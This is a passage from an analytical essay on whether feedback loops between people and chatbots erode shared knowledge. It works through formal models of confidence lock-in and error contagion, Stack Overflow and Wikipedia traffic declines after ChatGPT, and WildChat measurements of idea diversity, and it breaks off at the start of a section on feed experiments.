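Trust drives the knowledge loss in this model. A trust of 1 means taking someone's stated confidence at face value, and 0.1 means counting a tenth of it. The chatbot's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the chatbot is λ₂. The loss comes from double counting, because people treat the chatbot's answer as independent evidence although it already contains their own views.

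When N = 101, 100 people talk to one chatbot. Suppose both trust levels are 0.1 and each person gains one extra unit of confidence. The chatbot's confidence then rises by a tenth of a unit for each person, or 10 units in total. Each person's confidence in turn rises by a tenth of those 10 units, which equals the original unit. This is exactly the threshold, (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. If both trust levels were 0.11, confidence would grow by 21 per cent on each round trip, and if both were 0.09, it would shrink by 19 per cent.

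Above the threshold, recycled confidence grows exponentially while fresh evidence arrives at a constant rate. New measurements soon have almost no effect on the group's estimate, which stays close to where early errors put it. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of converging on the truth. They ran 15 simulations at each of three settings. When the product (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ was 0.9, the group's estimate approached the truth, and when it was 1.1, every run settled on a false value.

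Recovery slows before this threshold. Each round trip multiplies a disturbance to confidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. In the example, 25 per cent of the disturbance remains after one round trip if both trust levels are 0.05, and 81 per cent remains if they are 0.09.

An analyst could still miss the slowing by using the usual indicator, lag-1 autocorrelation. A person's extra confidence takes one time step to reach the chatbot and another to come back. If independent shocks disturb everyone's confidence, then once the trend from accumulating evidence is gone, the lag-1 autocorrelation of people's confidence stays at zero up to the threshold, while the lag-2 autocorrelation rises to 1. On a real platform, the equivalent lag would be the time a chatbot takes to absorb its users' views and return them, perhaps the months between model versions.

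Trust has to fall below the threshold to reverse the lock-in, but not far below it, so the lock-in also lacks the hysteresis of a fold. Suppose confidence grows by 10 per cent a step for 100 steps, and people then become more sceptical, so that it shrinks by 10 per cent a step. The excess disappears after about 90 more steps, and beliefs respond to the evidence again. People who have held a belief firmly for years may not behave as this equation predicts.

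Qiu and colleagues warn against reading the formula to mean that a chatbot with millions of users must be far past the threshold. Trust tends to fall as groups grow, so a poll of 5 million people may sway someone less than a talk with five friends. They also simulated 100 language-model agents that consulted a supposed authority, which learned its views from them. Opinions converged near one extreme on all four topics. This result supports the idea of a feedback loop but provides little evidence about where the loop's threshold lies or whether recovery slows before it is crossed.

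### Errors passed between people and AI

In *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, the economists Olivier Bos and Stefano Bosi track two state variables: the average distortion of people's beliefs, e, and the distortion of AI output, q. Zero means agreement with the truth. In its reduced form, the model has two equations:

e(next) = (1 − δ)·[α(1 − μ)·e + (1 − κ)μ·q]

q(next) = γ·q + (1 − γ)·e

The driver of most interest is μ, AI's share of the information people take in. The rest comes from other people, and sharing multiplies their errors by an amplification factor α. A regulator filters out a fraction κ of the AI's errors, and people remove a fraction δ of all errors by checking or forgetting. In the second equation, the AI retrains on a mixture of current beliefs and old data, where the old data has weight γ.

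At the boundary between growth and decay, errors stay constant. The second equation then requires q to equal e, because the AI's distortion is a weighted average of its old value and society's. Putting q = e into the first equation gives the condition under which errors die out:

(1 − δ)·[α(1 − μ) + (1 − κ)μ] < 1

The retraining weight γ no longer appears, so it affects how fast errors grow or shrink but not which happens. The table shows the left-hand side when there is no filter and people remove 20 per cent of errors per period.

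| Amplification α | No AI (μ = 0) | Half AI (μ = 0.5) | All AI (μ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

When amplification (α) is 0.8, adding more AI moves the system towards the boundary but never reaches it. At 1.2, adding more AI moves the system away from the boundary. At 1.5, errors grow without AI, but an AI share above one half stops that growth. The equations multiply errors that people pass on by α, but not errors from AI, so when α exceeds 1, AI replaces a channel that magnifies errors with one that doesn't. The AI also adds no new errors and only repeats those it has learned.

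Bos and Bosi conclude the opposite, that a larger AI share requires stronger filtering if the network is stable without AI. In that case, the minimum filter given by their formula does rise with the AI share, but it is always negative, reaching at most −δ/(1 − δ), or −0.25 in this example, at an AI share of 1. They set negative values to zero elsewhere in the paper, which here means that no filter is needed at any AI share. When the network is unstable without AI, the required filter falls as the share rises. With amplification of 1.5, it is 50 per cent at an AI share of 0.25 and 12.5 per cent at a share of 0.4.

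What the slowing-down test shows therefore depends on what is driving the change. If amplification rises or people check less, the system can cross the boundary, and recovery slows as it gets close. If only the AI share rises, a stable system stays stable, but the indicators may still rise. For example, with amplification of 1.2 and no AI, an error in society shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in about 24 periods. If people got everything from an AI that kept 95 per cent of its old data at each retraining, this would take about 104 periods, because the AI would keep repeating errors that people had already dropped. Autocorrelation would then rise even though the system was not approaching a threshold. If the AI kept only half its old data, the time would fall to about 14 periods.

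### When checking depends on AI

All this changes if AI use affects how much people check. In a separate part of their paper, Bos and Bosi consider people who check less when AI content is more common and more distorted. They hold the AI's distortion fixed while people choose how much to check. If distortion instead follows its own equation, the effect on checking vanishes when distortion is close to zero, so small errors still die out. But a large burst of errors could discourage checking enough for the errors to persist.

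For example, suppose amplification is 1.2 and people at first remove 20 per cent of errors, a rate that falls in proportion to the AI share times the AI's distortion. Raising the AI share from 0.1 to 0.4 then roughly halves the distortion at which errors become self-sustaining. But if the AI keeps half its old data at each retraining, small errors die out slightly faster, with 94 per cent left after each period instead of 95. An early-warning indicator would show a slight gain in stability even though a single shock could tip the system more easily.

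### A bifurcation that the equations do not contain

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, describe a loop between human cognitive capacity H, the quality of shared data Q and the capability of AI models M. The driver u is the degree to which people hand their thinking over to AI, from 0 to 1. With some of the constants combined, the published equations are

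dH/dt = a(1 − u) − b·u·H + r₁

dQ/dt = c·H − k·u·M + r₂

dM/dt = g·Q − l·u·M + r₃

People build up capacity by thinking for themselves and lose it by relying on AI. Their thinking also improves the data, which AI-generated content degrades. Good data improves the models, while synthetic data hinders them. The r terms represent outside help such as education or data curation, and the other constants are positive.

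Wu and colleagues state that at some critical level of reliance the system goes through a transcritical bifurcation, in which two steady states meet and exchange stability, and that beyond this level it moves to a degraded state. The published equations cannot produce this bifurcation, because for any fixed u above zero they are linear in H, Q and M and have exactly one steady state.

The eigenvalues confirm that this state never loses its stability. An eigenvalue gives the rate at which one pattern of disturbance grows, or shrinks if its real part is negative. The first is −b·u, which is negative whenever u is positive. The other two solve

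λ² + l·u·λ + g·k·u = 0

The two solutions have a negative sum, −l·u, and a positive product, g·k·u. Both therefore have negative real parts, so every disturbance dies out whenever reliance is positive.

The result is a smooth decline, and recovery mostly speeds up along the way. With all the constants set to 1 and no outside help, human capacity settles at (1 − u)/u, so raising reliance, u, from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts capacity from 9 to 1. Over the same range, the slowest recovery rate rises from 0.05 to 0.25, so autocorrelation would fall while the community lost almost 90 per cent of its capacity. With other constants, one of the recovery rates can decline at high reliance, but never below half its peak.

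Wu and colleagues used a simulation to locate their critical level, which they placed where steady-state data quality changes most sharply with reliance. A sharp change alone does not make that point a bifurcation. The unlimited growth they describe at low reliance may also be slow convergence to a steady state. With the constants set to 1 and reliance at 0.01, human capacity takes 100 time units to close 63 per cent of the gap to its steady state, so a shorter simulation would show only growth.

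The model might still have a real threshold if its equations were changed. The published equation for H contains neither Q nor M, so better AI does not affect human thinking in the model, although the accompanying diagram shows that link. If people relied on AI more as it improved, u would depend on M, the equations would no longer be linear, and there might be several steady states.

### Similar stories, different warnings

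| Model | Threshold in the equations | Effect of the driver on recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | A fold if effort responds strongly enough to rewards | More accurate AI slows recovery, with or without a fold |
| Qiu and colleagues | Runaway confidence, reversible if trust falls | More trust slows recovery |
| *AI Contagion in Social Networks* | Growing errors, but a larger AI share alone does not cause them | A larger AI share can slow or speed up recovery |
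| Wu and colleagues | None at any positive level of reliance | More reliance mostly speeds up recovery |

The same verbal story is therefore compatible with a rising, flat or falling indicator. A fold appears only where behaviour responds to the state of knowledge, as in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, where people learn less because others have learned less. Where trust, checking or reliance is a fixed number, the equations are linear, and a linear system cannot have two separate stable states. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) find a different kind of threshold, a maximum update speed for an AI that trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Above that speed, no choice of training weights reliably improves learning across a broad range of settings. Because this threshold concerns good design rather than stability, it gives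 no reason to expect slower recovery.

Choosing between these models would require measuring how people respond to AI, such as how much less they learn or check when its answers improve. Evidence of decline is not enough, because falling activity on public knowledge sites fits several of the models. Kallel and El Louadi note that it would also fit the same reasoning moving into private chats and company wikis. Until someone estimates those responses, even a flat or falling warning indicator would not be reassuring.

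## Stack Overflow and Wikipedia after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. New questions there have almost stopped since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. This is the clearest decline yet observed in a shared source of knowledge, and anyone can download the monthly question counts. Analysts can therefore test in hindsight whether early-warning indicators would have given them more information than an ordinary chart of activity.

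### The fall on Stack Overflow

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites to separate ChatGPT's effect from other influences. Two cover mathematics, which ChatGPT handled badly at the time. The other two are Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The paper subtracts the change on these four sites from the change on Stack Overflow, which removes influences common to all five, such as Christmas.

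Over the 25 weeks after the release, posts (questions and answers together) fell by an average of 15 per cent relative to the other sites. By the end of April 2023 the gap was about 25 per cent. The researchers treat that as a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites were probably using ChatGPT too. Questions alone fell by an average of 10 per cent, though the evidence for that fall was weaker.

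In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) compared the number of questions on Stack Overflow with the same months a year earlier. They also found a marked fall, which del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put at roughly 20 per cent within 15 weeks. Daily visits to the site fell to about 12 per cent below a forecast based on traffic to other large websites. Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit's programming communities, which they attribute to stronger social ties there.

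These early estimates now look small. The table combines yearly question counts from PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) with survey figures on AI use from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

| Year | New questions | Compared with 2022 | Developers not using AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 100% | not asked |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 59% | 56% |
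| 2024 | 398,648 | 30% | 38% |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 8% | 21% |

The fall continued in 2026. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), an article on a German trade site, reports 109,120 questions for November 2022 and 969 for September 2026, a drop of 99 per cent. Recent monthly counts are only approximate. PPC Land reported 3,314 questions for December 2025 from an August query, while KIberblick reported 4,166 from an October query of the same public database. The database leaves out deleted questions, but deletions can't explain the higher October count.

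### A smaller change at Wikipedia

Early research found little effect of ChatGPT on Wikipedia. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared 12 language editions before and after ChatGPT's release and found significantly lower page views only in the Swedish edition. The number of edits changed in several languages, but ChatGPT was unavailable in most of them, so it probably wasn't the cause.

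An average over a whole Wikipedia edition could hide losses on the articles that a chatbot replaces most easily. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) looked for such losses in 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020. The researchers had GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, write an article under each title, and scored how closely its text matched the real one. Among articles up to six months old, those that GPT-3.5 imitated well lost about 29,000 views a month relative to the rest. They also lost about seven edits a month, but this drop was not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

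The easily imitated articles lost views only relative to the other articles, whose views rose while theirs barely changed. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021, so the other group may include more articles about later news, and a few big stories in 2023 could have raised its views even if ChatGPT had no effect.

More recent traffic data do show an absolute fall. Search Engine Journal's *Wikipedia Traffic Down As AI Answers Rise* (2025) reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, noticed unusually high traffic around May 2025 that looked human but came from bots designed to escape detection. After the Foundation reclassified its March to August traffic, human page views for those months were roughly 8 per cent lower than in 2024. The Foundation thinks AI search and social platforms are likely causes.

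In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, the Wikimedia Foundation warns that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers and donors, but this is a prediction rather than a measured decline. Lyu and colleagues expect editors to react more slowly than readers, so stable editing in the first year after ChatGPT's release is weak evidence that editing will still be stable in the fifth.

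### Would the indicators have given a warning?

None of these studies was designed to test whether recovery was slowing before November 2022. We can therefore only infer what the indicators would have shown from theory and the shape of the data.

Theory predicts no warning of the break itself because ChatGPT's release was a sudden change, like a jump in a lake's nutrient supply. Within weeks of the release, millions of programmers could ask a capable chatbot a question, which almost none could do before.

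Stack Overflow was already in decline, though, and a slower pressure might have been weakening it. A surge in questions early in the pandemic would have made indicators for those years hard to read. In April 2020, users asked 182,854 questions, 18 per cent more than that year's monthly average. A two-year rolling window would include this surge until spring 2022. Variance would probably have risen in 2020, giving a false warning, and fallen in the months before ChatGPT arrived, suggesting that the risk had passed.

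After the release, variance would have been misleading in another way. If the monthly count always fluctuates by 10 per cent of its level, a fall from 109,120 questions to 969 shrinks the variance by a factor of nearly 13,000, which an analyst could take for growing stability. Using logarithms solves that problem, but counting noise still rises from 0.3 per cent of the level to 3.2 per cent. As with the holiday hashtags, this added noise lowers autocorrelation, which would look like faster recovery.

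### Was it a critical transition?

O'Brien and colleagues' five criteria, which they drew up for lakes, give a mixed answer for Stack Overflow.

Weekly posts on Stack Overflow had been falling by about 7,000 a year since 2016, then fell by about 20,000 in six months. Questions kept falling, by an average of 7 per cent a month until December 2024 and 13 per cent a month from then until September 2026.

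This acceleration could reflect feedback, in which people stop asking because others have stopped answering. The survey figures provide a rough check. If programmers who adopted AI tools stopped asking questions and everyone else carried on as before, the last two columns of the table would match. They nearly do in 2023, but by 2025 questions had fallen to 8 per cent of their earlier level while 21 per cent of developers still did not use AI. Feedback would explain the difference, but so would better AI, heavier use of it, or the continuation of the older decline.

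Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions, perhaps because a smaller audience makes answering less rewarding. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven communities on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. Where AI answers questions best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half, while there was little change among committed regulars. On Stack Overflow itself, regulars may be less likely to stay. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports on a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, which found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. Both patterns could feed a loop, since newcomers are the people who would later answer questions,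 but nobody has measured how strong that loop is.

The driver is the only criterion with a clear answer, at least for ChatGPT's release, which was sudden. Adoption then took years, and the earlier pressures were gradual. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, programmers began moving around 2020 to Discord and Telegram groups, where asking was easier. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49 per cent of which were closed, got no response or received negative scores without explanation. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg adds the 2023 moderators' strike and later policy changes on AI content, and concludes that AI alone can't account for everything after 2022.

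If Stack Overflow had two stable states, its question counts would stay near two different levels for long periods. Users asked more than two million questions in every year from 2013 to 2017, which is one such period. Monthly counts were close to 1,000 in August and September 2026, but two months are too few to tell a second stable state from a pause in a decline to zero.

Hysteresis is impossible to judge, because AI use has only grown and would have to fall to test for it. Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT in 2023 is a weak natural experiment. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note a spike in the use of tools for bypassing such blocks, and a short interruption would give a community little time to re-form.

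### Routine questions or the public record?

The fall may have done little harm. A programmer who gets a good answer in seconds is better off, and the archive of roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers is still there. In a company post quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), an executive argues that critics mistake a change in how people reach knowledge for a loss of knowledge. In the company's 2026 survey, 64 per cent of respondents said they visited the site less often for simple questions. Developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI answers.

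The best evidence for this view comes from *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which sampled 30 Python programming questions a day from November 2020 to November 2025 and used a language model to grade their difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33 per cent of the sample before ChatGPT to 7 per cent at the end, while advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent. Easy questions on common topics declined, and rare topics gained share.

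The grading is less certain than these figures suggest. Four human judges graded 324 questions, but the researchers checked the model only against the 124 on which the judges agreed, which left out the questions that people found hard to classify. A separate measure, the number of branches and loops in the posted code, rose by only about 5 per cent relative to its earlier trend across 13 languages. But Burtch and colleagues had already found longer words in questions soon after the release, so three rather different measures changed in the same direction.

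The number of advanced questions can fall sharply even as their share of all questions rises. If the whole site followed the Python sample, users asked about 16,400 advanced questions in November 2022 and 2,200 in December 2025, a fall of 86 per cent. In Han and colleagues' own model, total volume is only about 80 per cent below its earlier trend, which would make the loss of advanced questions about 28 per cent. The raw counts fell by much more than 80 per cent, so the 86 per cent estimate is probably closer.

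Harder questions are not necessarily better, either. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues measured quality by other users' votes and found that the share of badly rated questions stayed flat in the first six months. Duplicates make up only about 3 per cent of posts, so their disappearance can't explain the fall in posts. There is less evidence on novelty. Han and colleagues give the example of questions about OpenAI's programming interface, which grew nearly 19-fold as a share of the total. The advanced ones were linked to more new topics than the basic ones. People still bring new problems to the site, but one fast-growing topic is weak evidence about the rest.

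The case that shared knowledge is eroding is strongest for new software. A routine question about a tool released in 2026 has no answer in the archive, and if the programmer asks a chatbot, the solution stays in a private conversation. KIberblick points out that a public thread also had a date, objections and notes about which versions an answer no longer worked for. AI models learned much of their programming from such threads, and it is unclear whether documentation and code alone can replace them. Acemoglu and colleagues model this loss of shared knowledge, but a falling question count doesn't establish that the stock of knowledge is shrinking.

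### What a plain chart showed, and when

A chart of yearly questions on Stack Overflow would have shown a decline well before ChatGPT. The total peaked at 2,183,926 in 2016 and was 20 per cent lower by 2019. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the decline earlier, to about 2014, when the monthly count peaked.

Stack Overflow posts began to fall steadily behind those on the comparison sites about eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, a preprint published on 14 July 2023, already put the average fall at 16 per cent. Weekly posts were then still around two thirds of their level before ChatGPT. An analyst who needed 50 weeks of data from after the release to estimate autocorrelation would have had to wait until November, and even then the standard error would have been too large to detect moderate slowing.

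Plain charts can also raise false alarms. In *Are reports of StackOverflow's fall greatly exaggerated?* (August 2023), Orosz examined a blog post that blamed ChatGPT for a 50 per cent fall in Stack Overflow's traffic. Stack Overflow replied that the chart behind such claims used outdated data. The company had reclassified its analytics cookie in May 2022, after which Google Analytics counted fewer visitors. It acknowledged only a small decline. Wikipedia's disguised bots caused the opposite error by hiding a fall. Question counts avoid both problems because each question leaves a public record.

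Stack Overflow had nearly emptied by 2026, much sooner than expected from its earlier decline. In 2022 it had 60,000 posts a week, and that number had been falling by 7,000 a year, so an analyst who extended the trend would have expected the site to empty in about 2031. A better forecast would have needed data on what was driving the decline, such as regular tests of how well AI systems answered Stack Overflow questions. Those tests might also have shown which topics would decline first. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts fell most for the programming languages with the most public code, which gave ChatGPT the most material to learn from.

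## Diversity of ideas in chatbot conversations

Questions that people no longer post on sites like Stack Overflow may still appear in chatbot logs. Qiu and colleagues used such logs to look for a different warning sign, a fall in the diversity of ideas people express. They propose that this fall happens before a false belief becomes fixed, so it could be an early indicator of lock-in.

### A simulated population and its authority

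They first looked for this in their simulation of 100 agents whose opinions converged near an extreme. A small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played both the agents and the authority they consulted. The agents' starting opinions came from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. In each round the authority summarised all 100 opinions, and each agent then revised its own. A larger model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with the most extreme positions at the two ends.

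One topic was whether US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring earlier. Opinions started in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds almost all were close to 0.9. Diversity was already falling before opinions reached their final position, so the researchers regard a loss of diversity as an early sign. But the agents received no new evidence during the discussion, so nothing could have reversed the shift.

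The choice of language model may also greatly affect how much opinions converge. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, had groups of ten agents discuss electric-car subsidies for 20 rounds, with a different model for each group. The standard deviation of opinion started at 0.47 and ended between 0.08 and 0.36, depending on the model. In a control condition, the agents answered the same questionnaire repeatedly without hearing from each other. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 still converged, to 0.14, while those based on GPT-4.1 moved apart, to 0.60. Without such a control, researchers could mistake convergence caused by the model's own leanings for the effect of a feedback loop.

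People may also change their beliefs less readily than simulated agents. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) reports that language models standing in for people changed their beliefs more than the people did. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. In the simulations of *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), adding a neutral chatbot to a like-minded group moved the group's opinions towards the middle.

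### Measuring diversity in WildChat

To study real conversations, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a public dataset from a website that gave people free access to OpenAI's models if they agreed to share their chats. It holds 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over a year. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations whose first 75 characters matched those of more than 75 others, because most of these probably came from software rather than people.

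A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, yielding about 5.4 million concepts in all. The researchers arranged these in a tree, with small clusters of related concepts inside larger ones. They focused on the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

Their main measure, lineage diversity, starts from two concepts drawn at random from people's messages. Let T be the number of concepts in the whole tree and S the number in the smallest cluster that contains both. Then

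diversity = 1 − log(average of T/S) / log T

Suppose the tree has 10,000 concepts. "Abortion" and "euthanasia" share a cluster of 100 concepts on medical ethics, so T/S is 100. "Abortion" and "tariffs" share no cluster smaller than the whole tree, so T/S is 1. Diversity would be 0.5 if every pair were like the first and 1 if every pair were like the second.

A single popular subject can lower the diversity score considerably while most conversations remain as varied as before. For example, if one pair in ten is as closely related as "abortion" and "euthanasia" and the rest are unrelated, the average of T/S is 10.9 and diversity falls to 0.74. Diversity falls just as far if one pair in 1,000 consists of the same concept twice.

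The measure also counts subjects rather than opinions. Two people who ask a chatbot for arguments on opposite sides of the abortion debate both add the concept "abortion". In the simulation, the researchers measured how much agents disagreed about a fixed question, but in WildChat they measured the range of subjects in people's messages, which could narrow while disagreement grew.

### Did new model versions bend the trend?

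Over the year, the diversity of value-related concepts fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. Both trends were statistically significant. Users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but the researchers doubt that this explains the difference for value-related concepts. The evidence for a general decline was stronger when they put the suspected software traffic back in, which raises doubts about how well the measure tracks human ideas.

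They then tested whether the trend in diversity changed when the website switched to a new version of a model. They used a method called regression kink design, fitting separate curves before and after each switch and comparing their slopes at the switch date. If diversity rises by 0.01 a month before a switch and falls by 0.01 a month afterwards, for example, the slope has changed by −0.02. If newer versions were trained on more recent human data, each switch should strengthen the feedback loop. Most other influences, such as a growing number of users, change gradually and should not cause an abrupt change in slope on that date.

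On the main measure, the trend in diversity turned downwards at all three switches in the data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5. The evidence is weakest for the second GPT-3.5 switch, where only two of the six versions of the diversity measure showed a significant downward turn and one pointed upwards.

A further analysis followed individual users in the most active 1 per cent and controlled for date, language, conversation length and other differences. In all six regressions, diversity was lower after more version changes, but only two of the results were significant. The result for the main measure was just short of significance (p = 0.07). If the six tests were independent, two or more would be significant by chance about 3 per cent of the time. Because they use overlapping data, the true figure is probably higher.

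### What else could explain the drops

Qiu and colleagues describe their results as early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why diversity dropped after the switches to new versions, since something else may have changed at about the same time. They think it unlikely that the drops came from people leaving for rival chatbots, because rivals did not release models on the same dates. But a new version also differs from the old one in ways unrelated to learning from users. If it writes better code or refuses more political requests, people will ask it different things. The researchers recommend randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for some users.

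Changes in who uses a chatbot can also look like changes in what people think. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that individual habits barely changed. Most population-wide trends came from newcomers who used the chatbot differently. Copilot users did cover roughly 10 to 30 per cent fewer kinds of task and subject by the end of their recorded use, while all but the most active WildChat users covered more. Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat users resemble Copilot's heaviest users, so they are a poor guide to the general public.

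Individuals can each become less varied without becoming more like each other. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied how 7,955 WildChat users phrased their requests. Regular users typically settled on two to four ways of wording them within about five sessions, but these differed from user to user. When 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again, which suggests that a new model can prompt people to explore. This result does not contradict the downward bends, because it concerns wording and a change of model that users chose.

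### Are writing, opinions and research becoming more alike?

Experiments provide the best evidence that AI can make people's work more similar. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people who received a story idea from a language model wrote stories that were more alike than those of unaided writers. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, reanalysed the 293 stories and found the same effect with three models for comparing texts.

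AI's effect on the diversity of ideas seems to depend on which part of the work people hand over to it. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote metaphors. Taken together, their metaphors became more alike when AI supplied the ideas, but not measurably so when AI only polished ideas people had thought of themselves.

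Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, similarly found that the code in 61,565 programming contest entries had become more alike in its wording, but the contestants' approaches to the problems had not. By May 2026, about 92 per cent of the entries that set a random seed (an arbitrary starting number) used 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts in which style also became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. Style does not always converge, however. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI put much more AI-written text into their essays, but the range of their vocabulary hardly changed.

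Evidence from whole platforms is weaker, partly because a common measure of similarity is faulty. Liu and Shu examined 6.06 million comments from two political forums on Reddit. An earlier study by Liu had found that conservatives' comments became more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments changed much less. To test that finding, they replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which removed any link to author, date or topic. Even so, 81 per cent of the difference between the two groups remained, which means the measure had mostly reflected the length of comments.

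Neither camp showed a sudden change after ChatGPT's release once length was taken into account. The two camps became more alike between 2019 and 2022, too early for ChatGPT to be the cause. Across 575,000 Stack Exchange answers, those on technical sites appeared to become more uniform after ChatGPT's release, but length again accounted for the whole effect. Major political events also made Reddit comments more alike, for less than six weeks at a time. Analysts using similarity as a warning would need to distinguish these episodes from a lasting loss of diversity. On the open web, they would also need to distinguish human writing from AI writing, since *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about 24 per cent of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026.

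There is less evidence on opinions. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports an experiment in which people discussed a contested question with a chatbot. Their ratings changed by 0.12 points more than those of people who read fixed statements, and the difference was not significant. The chatbot's position changed by 1.2 points, mostly towards the user's. A feedback loop needs influence in both directions, but here the chatbot had little influence on people, at least within a single conversation.

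In science, AI's effect on the diversity of ideas may depend on what a tool provides. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 41.3 million papers and found that research using AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics and led to 22 per cent less engagement among later researchers. Most of these data predate chatbots, and the paper attributes the narrowing largely to AI being easiest to use where data are plentiful.

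AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, had the opposite effect by supplying missing data. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins that already had one.

### Less disagreement, slower correction

The trend in diversity is itself the signal, whereas critical slowing down appears only in the fluctuations around a trend. Diversity can fall whether or not a bifurcation is approaching, so measuring it could reveal a gradual decline that the standard indicators would miss. But no theory gives a threshold below which diversity is dangerously low. A fall in lineage diversity from 0.8 to 0.7 might mean that beliefs are locking in, or only that people have found a popular new use for chatbots.

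Diversity of ideas also falls when people learn. In Qiu and colleagues' formal model, people end up agreeing with each other whether they settle on something true or something false.

The two kinds of indicator seem to make opposite predictions, since slowing down should raise variance and homogenisation should lower it. But the first is variance over time and the second is variance across people, and both changes can happen together. Suppose many people estimate the same quantity. Let x be one person's error and m the group's average error. Without AI, people correct 20 per cent of their error in each period by checking the evidence. They then start giving a weight w to a chatbot that simply repeats the group's average opinion:

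x(next) = w·m + (1 − w)·0.8·x + shared shock + personal shock

In a large group the personal shocks cancel out, so a fraction 0.8 + 0.2w of the average error carries over from one period to the next. Only 0.8(1 − w) of a person's difference from the average carries over. The table assumes that both kinds of shock have a variance of 1.

| Weight on the chatbot | Lag-1 autocorrelation of the average | Variance of the average over time | Variance across people |
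|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 5.3 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 25.3 | 1.0 |

As people rely more on the chatbot, they disagree less with each other, but the group drifts further from the truth and takes longer to return. The correlation between any two people's errors rises from 0.50 to 0.96, which fits the earlier prediction that neighbours become more correlated as a transition approaches.

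If the chatbot gives the correct answer instead of repeating the average, a weight of 0.5 still reduces the variance across people to 1.2. But the autocorrelation of the average falls to 0.40, because the group corrects its errors faster. An analyst could therefore tell the two chatbots apart by also tracking the group's average answer over time, but not by tracking diversity alone. Tracking the average would require asking people the same questions repeatedly, because the subjects they raise with a chatbot do not show what they believe.

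## Recommendation feeds: what experiments show about recovery

In a feed experiment, researchers change what a random group of social media users sees, leave other users' feeds alone, and later ask both groups the same questions. Earlier tests inferred slow recovery from noise in the data. A feed experiment could measure recovery directly, by shifting people's attitudes and timing how long those attitudes take to return to where they were. The large experiments so far measured attitudes while the changed feed was still running or a day after it ended, so they did not measure recovery.

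### Why the length of a trial matters

Let y be the difference in attitude between treated and untreated users, c the weekly push from the changed feed, and k the recovery rate. While the changed feed is running,

dy/dt = c − k·y

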